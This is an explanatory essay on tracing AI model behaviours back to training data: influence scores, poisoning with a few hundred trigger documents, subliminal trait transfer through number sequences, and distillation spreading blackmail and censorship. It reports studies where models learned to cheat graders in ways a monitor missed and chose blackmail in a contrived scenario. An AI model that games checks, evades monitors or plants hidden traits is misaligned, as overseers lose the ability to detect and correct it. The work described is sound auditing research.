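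Most of the experiments used small games and simulations. In a game where the agent had to cross a frozen lake, the records that most harmed learning often had the wrong sign on their advantage, so training rewarded bad moves and punished good ones. The researchers confirmed this by simulating many continuations of each move. In a driving simulation, they followed how the agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those that rewarded slowing down or punished other actions, whatever the traffic. Later, the influential records came mainly from similar situations. Once the agent had learned the behavior, nearly all influence scores were close to zero, so an auditor who examined only the end of the run would have missed what caused the behavior.

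Removing harmful records also improved training. Across the games and simulations, the agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. When the researchers trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, their filter discarded about half the attempts in each round and cut the total running time to about a quarter. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also uses approximate attribution to filter a language model's attempts during PPO, and reports more efficient training. These results show that the scores contain useful information about the next update, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't be clearly interpreted as the effect of removing a record from the whole run.

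*RL-IF* (2026) addresses this limitation by tracking influence across rounds. Its tests remove a sample from the training run and measure how the final result changes. They show that attribution within a single round can misrepresent long-term effects and tends to overestimate the value of samples from late in an episode.

Filtering attempts can also fail when the filter misses some of the bad behavior. Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied models that could earn reward by cheating, with a monitor that detected only some of the cheating. Removing the flagged attempts did not stop the models from learning to cheat, and penalizing those attempts taught them to cheat in undetected ways. Influence scores could fail as a filter for the same reason. In reinforcement learning, a form of cheating that the filter misses earns reward and becomes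 more common, whereas missed examples in a fixed dataset do not increase in number.

Cloud's alternative keeps the flagged attempts but lets them update only a separate set of parameters, which the developer later removes. The method reduced or stopped the cheating in models with up to 8 billion parameters and preserved improvements on the intended tasks. It limits the damage from bad attempts without identifying the cause of each behavior.

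### Measuring what training selects for

Another approach tracks how common a trait is among the model's attempts during reinforcement learning and measures the training pressures that make it more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) introduced this mathematical framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It explains changes in the whole population of attempts, whereas attribution estimates the contribution of particular examples.

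*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, published a month earlier, takes a related approach using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the others, and suppose an update multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor w, whose average is 1. The share of attempts with the trait then changes by

ΔT = Cov(w, s),

the covariance between the factor and the trait. For example, suppose that 20% of attempts flatter the user, and that the update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the other attempts by 0.95. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises to 24%.

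A trait can spread during training even if the grader doesn't reward the trait itself. In one simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. The Price equation tracked these changes closely. A model could come to favor one company in the same way, if the attempts that happened to favor that company were also better written. The auditor might then find nothing wrong with the grader or with any particular score.

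The mixture of tasks can also cause a trait to spread. The simplified model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favors reasoning about how to get reward, even if it is rare at first. Apollo Research's framework similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, variety favors strategies that work across many environments. If this is right, attribution might give every environment a score near zero, because removing any one of them would leave the training almost as varied.

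## When the cause is spread over many documents

As with training environments, each document may have a score near zero even though the documents together produced the behavior. A single document can also get too much credit. The meaning of a score depends on how the documents' effects combine, as three simple cases show.

Let φ measure favoritism toward Corvin Bank. Suppose first that 10,000 news articles each raise φ by 0.0001. These small contributions add up to an increase of 1.

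Suppose instead that the training data contains 20 copies of one press release, and each copy closes half of the remaining gap between φ and its maximum of 1. With k copies, φ is 1 − 0.5ᵏ. The copies are redundant, since any few of them would produce most of the effect.

Finally, documents can act in combination. Suppose one document describes a fictional adviser who always recommends Corvin, and another identifies the model as that adviser. φ might then rise by 1 only when the training data includes both.

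| Case | Effect of removing one document | Sum of those effects | Effect of removing all the documents | Effect of including only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many weak contributions | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Redundant documents | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Combination | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Adding up the individual effects gives the right total only for the weak contributions. For the redundant press releases, the sum is 50,000 times too small. An influence function would also underestimate the total, because every copy would have a gradient close to zero once the model had learned the text. For the combination, each document gets credit for the whole effect, so the sum counts it twice.

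The last two columns also matter for retraining checks. Removing a few suspicious documents may not change the behavior if other documents also produce it. If the suspicious documents have their effect only in combination with other training data, training on them alone may not produce the behavior. An auditor who runs only one of these checks could clear documents that were partly responsible.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes what may be a real case of redundancy. A model trained on another model's answers had picked up unwanted behaviors, including confusion about the date. Dropping certain small sets of prompts from the training data did not remove the confusion, but replacing the answers to those prompts with a different model's answers did. One explanation is that the rest of the data could still teach the behavior, while the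 new answers taught the model something else.

### Adding up weak signals

Weak contributions are hard to find one at a time because influence scores contain errors. Suppose the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.001. An article that raises φ by 0.0001 has an effect a tenth of that size, so its score is useless for identifying it. If the 10,000 articles are part of a corpus of a million documents, about 130 of them would be among the 10,000 highest-scoring documents, compared with 100 in a random selection of the same size.

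The total for the group is much more informative. The real effects add up to 1. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is only

√10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The signal is now 10 times the typical error instead of a tenth of it.

Adding up a group's influence scores works only if the auditor chooses the group without using those scores. Even if no document had any effect, the 10,000 highest scores out of a million would add up to about 27, because the highest scores would be those with the largest positive errors. The auditor could, for example, group documents by publisher or subject, or choose them with one set of queries and measure them with another whose errors are unrelated.

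Shared errors are a more serious problem. A query that partly measures the length of an answer may favor every long document, and an approximation that ignores part of the network will ignore it for every document. If the errors of any two documents have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the sum of N scores becomes

σ√(N + N(N − 1)r),

where σ is the standard deviation of one error. With r = 0.01, a correlation too weak to notice in a plot, this comes to about 1.0 for the 10,000 articles. The typical error is then as large as the effect. Adding more documents would hardly help, because the shared part of the error grows as fast as the signal.

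The auditor could remove some of this bias by subtracting the total for a comparison group of 10,000 articles of similar length and style that have nothing to do with banks. Any error common to both groups would cancel, but an error that affects only articles about banks would remain.

### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues gave early evidence that some abilities have more diffuse sources than others. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, 40 queries were answers to factual questions and 40 were worked solutions to simple math problems, such as finding the slope of a line.

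The documents that influenced the factual answers were mostly specific to one question. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the math problems. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Many of the missing answers to arithmetic steps appeared elsewhere in the sample, in documents that were not especially influential.

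A document that influenced the solution to one math problem tended to influence solutions to other problems of the same type. Many of the top documents for slope problems explained the method or implemented it in code. After the researchers adjusted for how much information each answer contained, individual documents usually had less influence on math solutions than on factual answers. They concluded that the models had learned general procedures from many documents instead of looking up solutions.

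For the 35-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on math solutions than on factual answers, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it. However, they could not rule out noise, because the top document for the math problem with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that problem. "Diffuse" can therefore mean that each document has little influence, or that no small group accounts for most of the total, and the two do not always occur together.

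The sample of 2.5 billion tokens was also only a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents were so relevant. Their retraining check covered fine-tuning data, not the pretraining documents in the main study.

If a hidden objective works more like a procedure than a fact, the training documents behind it may each have a small but similar effect on many different answers. An auditor could test for this by scoring the same documents against prompts about Corvin's loans, insurance and lawsuits, then checking whether the scores correlate. The prompts would need to differ in format as well as subject, because some of the correlation between scores for different math problems seemed to come from how the solutions laid out their steps.

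### When no single source matters

The clearest evidence of redundancy comes from image generators. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how much a generated image would change if any one source had been left out of the training data. They studied diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise. Depending on the dataset, a source was a single image, all the photographs of one person, or all the works of one artist.

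Retraining a model for every source would have taken too much compute, so the researchers built models from which a source's influence could be removed exactly. Each model averages the predictions of several components, which are trained separately on different parts of the data. Switching off every component trained on a particular artist's work leaves a model that the artist never influenced. With 12 components, for example, there are 924 ways to choose six, which is enough to assign a different set of six to each of the 744 artists in one of the datasets. Because the sets differ, switching off one artist's components leaves at least one that was trained on each of the other artists.

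For each generated image, Dai and Gifford removed every source in turn, kept the random noise the same, and recorded the largest change. Across 24 models trained on 256 to 162,770 images, this largest change shrank as the training set grew, a trend they call attribution decay. The trend also appeared in a smaller test with 1,282 ordinary diffusion models trained on handwritten digits, so the unusual design of the main models does not explain it.

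Resemblance also became a worse guide to causes as the training set grew. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced a landscape whose closest match in the data was a painting by the 18th-century artist Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the landscape largely unchanged. When a model trained on only 1,336 artworks produced a picture close to a painting attributed to Robert Campin, removing Campin's work changed the picture significantly.

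Dai and Gifford divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, so that each removal took out the same share of the data regardless of the dataset's size. The largest resulting change still shrank as the dataset grew, so the smaller share that one source makes up in a larger dataset does not fully explain the decline. They suspect that the features a model needs are repeated throughout a large dataset, so the remaining images can replace almost anything that is missing. If so, removing near-duplicates from the data might make outputs easier to attribute.

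Most images still changed a little. Of 3,731 black-and-white digits from one model, only 14 stayed exactly the same whichever source the researchers removed. Large image generators also occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly, and those outputs clearly have a source.

These are image models, and MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the question as open for large language models. Dai and Gifford expect similar results elsewhere because redundancy is a property of the data, and text contains plenty of it. Their experiments concern individual images, people and artists, so they leave open whether an auditor could attribute an output to a larger group, such as an entire genre.

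### Scoring categories of text

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied group attribution to the pretraining data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They found scores for individual documents too noisy to interpret, so they grouped the documents using an existing classification. It has 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as literature in the format of customer support. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, scored all 5.68 million with TrackStar, and averaged the scores within each category. Averaging 10,000 scores shrinks independent errors by a factor of 100.

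The researchers compared four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, one part of MMLU tests knowledge of the social sciences, and another part tests knowledge of science and mathematics. The category averages for SocialIQA correlated at most 0.22 with those for any other benchmark, while the other three correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. Social reasoning therefore drew on different text from knowledge of the social sciences, which an auditor guessing from the subject alone would probably not expect.

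To test whether the high-scoring text mattered, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which further trains a finished model to forget particular documents. Within each topic, they compared forgetting influential text with forgetting randomly chosen text. The table shows the median extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from forgetting the influential text.

| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy | 95% interval |
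|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The test clearly supports the scores for SocialIQA, but for ARC-Challenge, forgetting random text did slightly more damage. Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for retraining because it changes a model that has already learned from the text. The researchers report that selective damage also occurred in two other open models, Comma and DCLM-Baseline, but the influential categories depended on the data and model, so an auditor could not simply reuse the Olmo results for another developer's model.

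The averages do not measure each category's total contribution either. The largest category in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a large category with a low average could contribute more than a small one with a high average. TrackStar also discards the size of each document's gradient.

A category is much less useful to an auditor than a list of documents. If the auditor learned only that the model's preference for Corvin came from "finance news," they would not know which claims had caused it, whether one publisher wrote most of them, or whether anyone had planted them. The developer could not remove all finance news without damaging the model's knowledge of finance. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* similarly cautions that the team's results do not amount to a simple rule such as adding literature to improve social reasoning.

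Averaging over a category can also hide the cause. If half of the documents promote a behavior and half suppress it equally, the average effect is zero. If only 1% of the documents affect φ, each by 0.0001, the average effect is 0.000001. With an error of 0.001 per score and 10,000 sampled documents, the error in the average is 0.00001. Grouping doesn't help in this case, because the effect is a tenth of the error, just as it is for a single document that affects φ.

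Grouping training data by source may be more useful for an audit than grouping it by topic, because a developer can stop using a supplier, a website or a model that writes training examples. Xiao and Aranguri did this with four of the models used to produce Olmo 2's preference data.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

Adding up scores assumes that a document contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports exceptions. In one experiment, the "poisoned" data showed an assistant gaming the grading of its work, with a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Developers sometimes add such prompts, known as inoculation prompts, so that a model will associate bad behavior with the instruction instead of adopting it generally. The clean data contained the original model's answers to similar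 tasks, with an ordinary prompt.

When given the inoculation prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time. Training it on 970 poisoned examples raised the rate only to 6.7%, but when clean examples replaced four fifths of the poisoned ones, the rate reached 15.7%. With the ordinary prompt, the model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, so testing without the inoculation prompt would have missed the problem.

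These figures are each run's highest rate during training, averaged over three runs. All the training sets were the same size, so additional training cannot explain the increase. When the researchers used math word problems as the clean data instead, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with poisoned data alone.

The effect extends beyond misalignment. The same researchers trained the model on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asked for the name of a bird and received an obsolete 19th-century one. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern names raised this rate to 71.9%, while the rate for other users stayed low.

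Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data resolves an ambiguity. In the poisoned examples, the task of naming birds and the name Michael always appear together, so the model could associate the old-fashioned style with either. It tends to associate the style with the task, and that association has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the style, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

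They express this in a simple regression model. Let nₚ and n_c be the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and let q measure how closely the two kinds of task match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly the starting model resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger (the name or prompt found only in the poisoned data). The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

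L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)].

The researchers' illustrative constants are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these constants and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

The formula also shows that influence scores can understate the effect of both clean and poisoned examples. If an example's score is the derivative of L with respect to the number of examples of its kind, the scores of all 100,000 clean examples in the mixture add up to less than 0.01, although removing all of them would lower L by 0.73. The clean examples act in combination with the poisoned ones and are also highly redundant with each other. A poisoned example scores more than 500 times as high in the mixture as in the poisoned data alone, so an auditor who scored a model trained only on the suspicious data could easily dismiss that example.

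This model is only a rough explanation because it cannot account for some runs in which a large amount of poisoned data was enough by itself. The language-model experiments used two small models and data that the researchers designed, so they do not show how often such interactions arise by accident. But they show that an auditor can't always safely judge a dataset without seeing the rest of the training data.

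### When a few hundred documents are enough

Some behaviors come from far fewer documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a particular phrase. According to Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 such documents reliably produced the behavior in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

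The clean text neither strengthened nor noticeably weakened the effect. But the behavior was simple, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviors, such as bypassing safety training. A hidden objective would probably be at least that complex.

Individual scores could be misleading even here. The planted documents did not have steady, additive effects. 100 of them failed to produce the behavior reliably in any model, and in the successful runs it appeared rather suddenly after the model had seen enough of them. If a corpus contained 500 planted documents, removing any one would probably change very little, because 250 are sufficient. But an auditor who found one could use it to find the rest, because the documents share an unusual phrase.

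Grouping and sampling documents help with diffuse causes but can hide a concentrated one. The corpus that Matlin and colleagues studied contains about 1.26 billion distinct documents. If 250 of them were planted, a random sample of 5.68 million would include about one, and averaging its score with thousands of others would make it almost invisible. To find such a cause, the auditor would have to search the whole corpus and look at individual documents with extreme scores.

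## When the data was written by another model

Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers from an existing one, the teacher. The student can pick up one of the teacher's traits even if no reader would notice the trait in the answers. An auditor who finds one planted document can recognize the others by the phrase they share, but the teacher's answers may contain no such clue. So even if an attribution method correctly identifies the documents that caused a behavior, the auditor may read them and find nothing that explains it.

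### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an extreme case that they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurs with code and written-out reasoning. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that some transfer is expected when a student trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. But the preference also passes to students that see only the tokens the teacher produced.

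Part of the explanation is that the teacher and student usually start as the same model. Suppose both begin with the same parameters, and the teacher acquires a trait φ through a small change in its parameters, δ. On any input, this alters the teacher's outputs by about Fδ, where F is again the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student learns to match the teacher by minimizing half the squared difference between their outputs, its first step with learning rate η is

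ηFᵀFδ.

The inner product of this step with δ is η‖Fδ‖², which can't be negative. If δ was a gradient step that raised φ, to a first approximation the student's step also raises φ or leaves it unchanged, whatever the inputs are about.

For example, a teacher and a student might start as copies of a model with two parameters, both zero. The first parameter determines how much the model likes owls, and the sum of the two affects which numbers it writes. Raising the teacher's first parameter by 0.1 makes it like owls and shifts its numbers by 0.1. Gradient descent on those numbers raises each of the student's parameters by 0.05, because both affect the numbers equally, and the student ends up liking owls half as much as the teacher does. If the student were a different model, whose numbers depended on the second parameter minus the first, matching the same shift would lower its first parameter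 by 0.05, and it would like owls less than before.

In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah show that a small image classifier trained only on random noise inherited its teacher's ability to classify handwritten digits, provided that the student and teacher started with the same weights.

### A preference as a direction

The calculation shows that a trait can pass through unrelated data, but it doesn't show what the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mostly learns a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behavior when added to its activations. Their teachers were copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and of a smaller Gemma model, each given a prompt such as "You love cats." The students were the same models, fine-tuned with adapters on 10,000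 of the teacher's number sequences.

The researchers computed a teacher vector, which is the average difference in activations between the cat prompt and a neutral prompt, and a student vector, which is the average change in activations that fine-tuning produced. The two became steadily more aligned during training. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the same teacher vectors.

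Several interventions showed that these vectors caused the behavior. Adding the student's vector to the original model gave it the preference without any fine-tuning. Resetting the fine-tuned student's activations along that one direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the prompt still told the teacher to love cats. A teacher given the vector but no such prompt passed on the preference.

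According to this account, a vector for "cat" has meaningful effects, such as making the model mention cats, and arbitrary ones, such as making it slightly more likely to write certain numbers. Filtering removes the meaningful effects from the data. The student can still reproduce the arbitrary ones by learning the vector, which also changes its answers about animals. Students even learned random vectors that had no meaning.

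This would also explain why a shared base model matters. Another model represents cats differently, so its cat vector does not help it predict the same numbers. Adding Olmo 3 7B's vectors for various traits made Olmo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with those traits.

The account also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, how strongly a vector changed the original model's preferences correlated at 0.75 with how well the preference passed to a student. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect, including raccoons and giraffes, did not transfer at all.

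Removing the vector from a student left some of the preference, and transfer was much weaker in Gemma than in Qwen. In three models, the preference passed to students only when the researchers trained adapters rather than all the weights. Transfer also required an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With plain SGD, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and masked the weak, consistent signal from the teacher. This suggests that attribution methods based on raw gradients could miss the signal for the same reason.

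Other experiments confirm that the effect is fragile. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes a test with five versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds. Two of the five accounted for most of the teaching and learning of the trait, and transfer was not clearly stronger when teacher and student shared a seed. Fine-tuning on almost any data can also shift a model's answers to questions like "What is your favorite tree?" An auditor who suspects a teacher therefore needs a control student, trained on similar data from a teacher without the trait.

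### Weak signals in each document

Let s be the instruction that gives the teacher its trait. For a prompt x and an answer y, define the gap

g(y) = log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x),

which measures how much more likely the instruction makes that answer. Some of the teacher's answers have negative gaps, but the average over all its possible answers can't be negative, because it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) bases its explanation on preference gaps of this general kind. The gaps vary between examples but are positive on average, and their small effects accumulate over training until the student's behavior changes. Transfer between different models was much weaker.

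If the auditor knew the instruction, they could use the gap to find which documents carried the most signal. Without knowing it, they can still use a query about the student's behavior, but the scores of individual documents may be too noisy to interpret, as with other weak contributions.

### Random numbers without a teacher

Influence scores can find this type of signal even in data that contains no message. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (November 2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with uniformly random ones between 0 and 999. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on all of them, then estimated how much training on each number made the model more likely to name an elephant, rather than one of 16 other animals, as its favorite. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the same lists but excluded 27% of the numbers from the loss.

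The original model named the elephant 17% of the time. Excluding the numbers that most discouraged this answer raised the rate to 80%, and excluding those that most encouraged it lowered the rate to almost zero. Excluding random numbers made little difference. The method also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, though it barely worked for polar bears. When the researchers instead excluded one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50%, so the scores were informative throughout the ranking.

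This result is preliminary, but it is an unusually clear retraining check because nobody could have chosen the numbers by reading them. An auditor given the highest-scoring numbers would have a correct list of causes but no explanation of why they mattered. The most effective numbers also varied between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different seeds or data orders. Training on numbers selected with scores from the original model, before it had trained on any numbers, raised the elephant rate to only about 25% to 28%.

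Attribution could easily miss the cause of the preference in this experiment. The numbers were random, so the preference came entirely from the choice of which ones to leave out. An auditor who had only the remaining numbers could score each one but would not see that choice. Developers routinely filter synthetic data, usually for quality or safety, and a filter could in principle select for a trait in the same way.

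### Traits that pass between model families

Subliminal learning mostly requires a shared base model, but some traits also pass between models that have little in common. In June 2026, Engels and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, studied three such traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The first was date confusion, in which the model doubted that the year was 2026 when summarizing recent documents. The second was negative emotion when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong. The third was blackmail in a scenario contrived to give the model the opportunity.

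To find the source, they fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts and varied only the answers. The student showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. Results with answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also pointed to the teacher as the source, since the student's scores tended to follow those of whichever model had written its data. Negative emotion, however, declined when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

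Engels and Nanda doubt that this is subliminal learning, because the teacher and student started from different weights. The student's scores also differed from the teacher's, with less date confusion than Gemini 3.1 Pro but more blackmail. The student may generalize from mild examples that a filter misses. Or it may learn what kind of assistant would have written all the answers, and adopt traits that such an assistant would probably have.

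The most useful result for an auditor concerns small groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts was enough to produce date confusion, and using Olmo's for only those prompts was enough to prevent it. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts that led to role-playing. But dropping either group from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

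*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) cites a replication with openly available models, which also found that political censorship transferred. For the blackmail test, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which chose blackmail almost every time, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

| Student's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts | 25.8% |
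| The same data without 844 role-playing prompts | 26.2% |
| The same data with another model's answers to those 844 prompts | 8.7% |

The same teacher did not pass blackmail on to a smaller Qwen student, so transfer is not automatic. In a test of censorship, a Llama student was trained on answers from a Qwen teacher that often denied documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. A filter found only four answers on sensitive Chinese topics among the 20,000. With those four removed, the trained student still denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced this to about 5%.

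The replication also tested whether a student might express as much negative emotion as its teacher because it had learned to identify itself as the same model. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but did not reduce its negative emotion.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, report a case without transfer. Their company, CTGT, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of an American model. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to China than on matched questions, but none of its students became more censored than the original model. Data about finance may have less effect on political answers than the broad mix of prompts in the replication. A student may or may not inherit a teacher's traits, so neither outcome should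 be assumed.

### Why replacing an answer can work better than deleting it

The influence formula helps to explain the difference between deletion and replacement. Deleting an answer y changes the behavior φ by about −I(y)/n. Replacing it with a different answer y′ changes φ by about

[I(y′) − I(y)]/n.

Suppose the teacher's answer has an influence score of 0.1, because the student has already learned the same thing from thousands of similar answers and the gradient is small. The student might assign the replacement a low probability, giving it a large gradient and a score of −2. Deleting the teacher's answer then lowers φ by 0.1/n, and replacing it lowers φ by 2.1/n. An auditor can calculate the replacement's score, I(y′), in advance because the formula also works for text the model hasn't trained on.

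This is only a local estimate, but Engels and Nanda likewise think replacement works better than removal for redundant data. Replacement also keeps the prompts the same, so the student doesn't have to generalize to a type of prompt missing from its training.

If replacing a set of answers reduces a behavior, the original answers may have caused it, or the new text may have reduced it on its own. Adding honest answers about China, for example, reduced the student's denials without replacing anything. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could replace an equal number of other answers with text from the same alternative teacher. If that works equally well, the benefit comes from the new text rather than from the choice of which answers to replace.

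### A direct test on inconspicuous data

*GhostBusters* (Rosser and colleagues, November 26, 2026) tested whether attribution can find a trait that a teacher model has spread inconspicuously across a dataset. It used data from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of deliberate poisoning, which found that some poisoned data still passes on a trait after filtering and paraphrasing.

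The figures below come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, so they deserve more caution than the researchers' own figures. Gemma 3 12B was both the teacher and the student. The teacher favored Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and each of the 4,000 poisoned answers had a clean counterpart.

The first task was to identify the trait without knowing what to look for. The researchers' gradient-based method, GradDiff, found themes of US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, which correspond closely to the four traits. A similar method based on activations found themes that were less clearly related to the traits. An auditor could use such themes to write a query for a trait that nobody had suspected.

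The second task was to find the responsible documents once the trait was known. The two methods that reduced the trait most were MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, and a language-model judge. Replacing documents with their clean counterparts generally worked better than deleting them. Replacing randomly chosen documents also helped, so part of the benefit came from adding clean data. The table shows how often the student mentioned the favored subject after the researchers replaced only 1% of the poisoned documents. SwapMagic is the researchers' new method.

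| Method of choosing documents | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| Random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

MAGIC did much better than the judge here, whereas a judge easily beat EK-FAC in Rosser and Lee's test. This is probably because the financial advice in their test was visibly bad while the answers here looked ordinary, though the attribution methods also differ. So if an auditor first checks the data with a language model and finds nothing wrong, the data could still be harmful.

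The researchers caution that their methods were slow and expensive, and might be difficult to apply to frontier models. They call the task unrealistically favorable because it is unusually easy to estimate how a change to the data will affect training. Their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative, though they did not have time to refine the methods. An auditor would also rarely have a clean counterpart for every suspicious document.

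*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another way to discover an unknown trait. It compares the parameter updates from fine-tuning on several datasets and estimates their shared direction by suppressing the directions in which they disagree. Greatly amplifying that direction makes the model mention the trait in response to unrelated prompts. The auditor could then write a query for the trait and search for the documents responsible. If amplification changes nothing and the method's assumptions hold, no trait of the kind it covers has transferred.

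### Tracing the trait back to the teacher

Even a perfect influence score can only trace a behavior to the synthetic document, not to the reason the teacher model wrote it that way. The teacher might have been following an instruction in its prompt, or it might have been shaped by its own training data or a reward during reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's goblin case, for example, the fine-tuning data that mentioned goblins was itself a product of an earlier reward.

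In principle, an auditor could repeat the attribution on the teacher. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the teacher's answers to the prompts x₁, …, xₙ, and let I(yᵢ) be the influence score of each answer on the student's behavior. A change to the teacher would increase that behavior in future students if it made the answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The query for the teacher is therefore

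ψ = (1/n) Σᵢ I(yᵢ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p is the teacher's probability and the scores stay fixed during differentiation. This has the same form as a judge-weighted query, with influence scores in place of the judge's marks. Applying an influence function to ψ would then rank the teacher's own training data.

This calculation would be fragile in practice. Errors in the student's scores would carry over into the query for the teacher, and the formula ignores any filtering between the teacher's answers and the student's training. It also requires the teacher's weights and training data, which may belong to another company.

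Testing the teacher's instructions is easier. If a system prompt is the suspected cause, the auditor can calculate the gap g(y) for each document and check whether documents with larger gaps have higher influence scores. A more convincing test would be to regenerate the answers without the instruction and train a new student on them. If the trait persists, it probably comes from the teacher's weights or the rest of the student's data.

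These tests depend on records that the developer would have to keep while creating the data.

| Record | What it would allow an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model that wrote each document | Add up influence scores by teacher, or replace one teacher's answers |
| The full prompt, including any system prompt, and the sampling settings | Generate the data again without a suspicious instruction |
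| Rejected answers, and the filter or judge that rejected them | Check whether the selection introduced the trait |
| Earlier versions of any text that a model rewrote | Find the step at which the trait appeared |
| The teacher's weights and training data | Repeat the attribution on the teacher |

Even the first of these records is useful. Xiao and Aranguri could remove four models' answers from Olmo 2's preference data only because they knew which model had written each one. Draganov and colleagues likewise recommend combining information about where data came from with audits of the dataset and the finished model.

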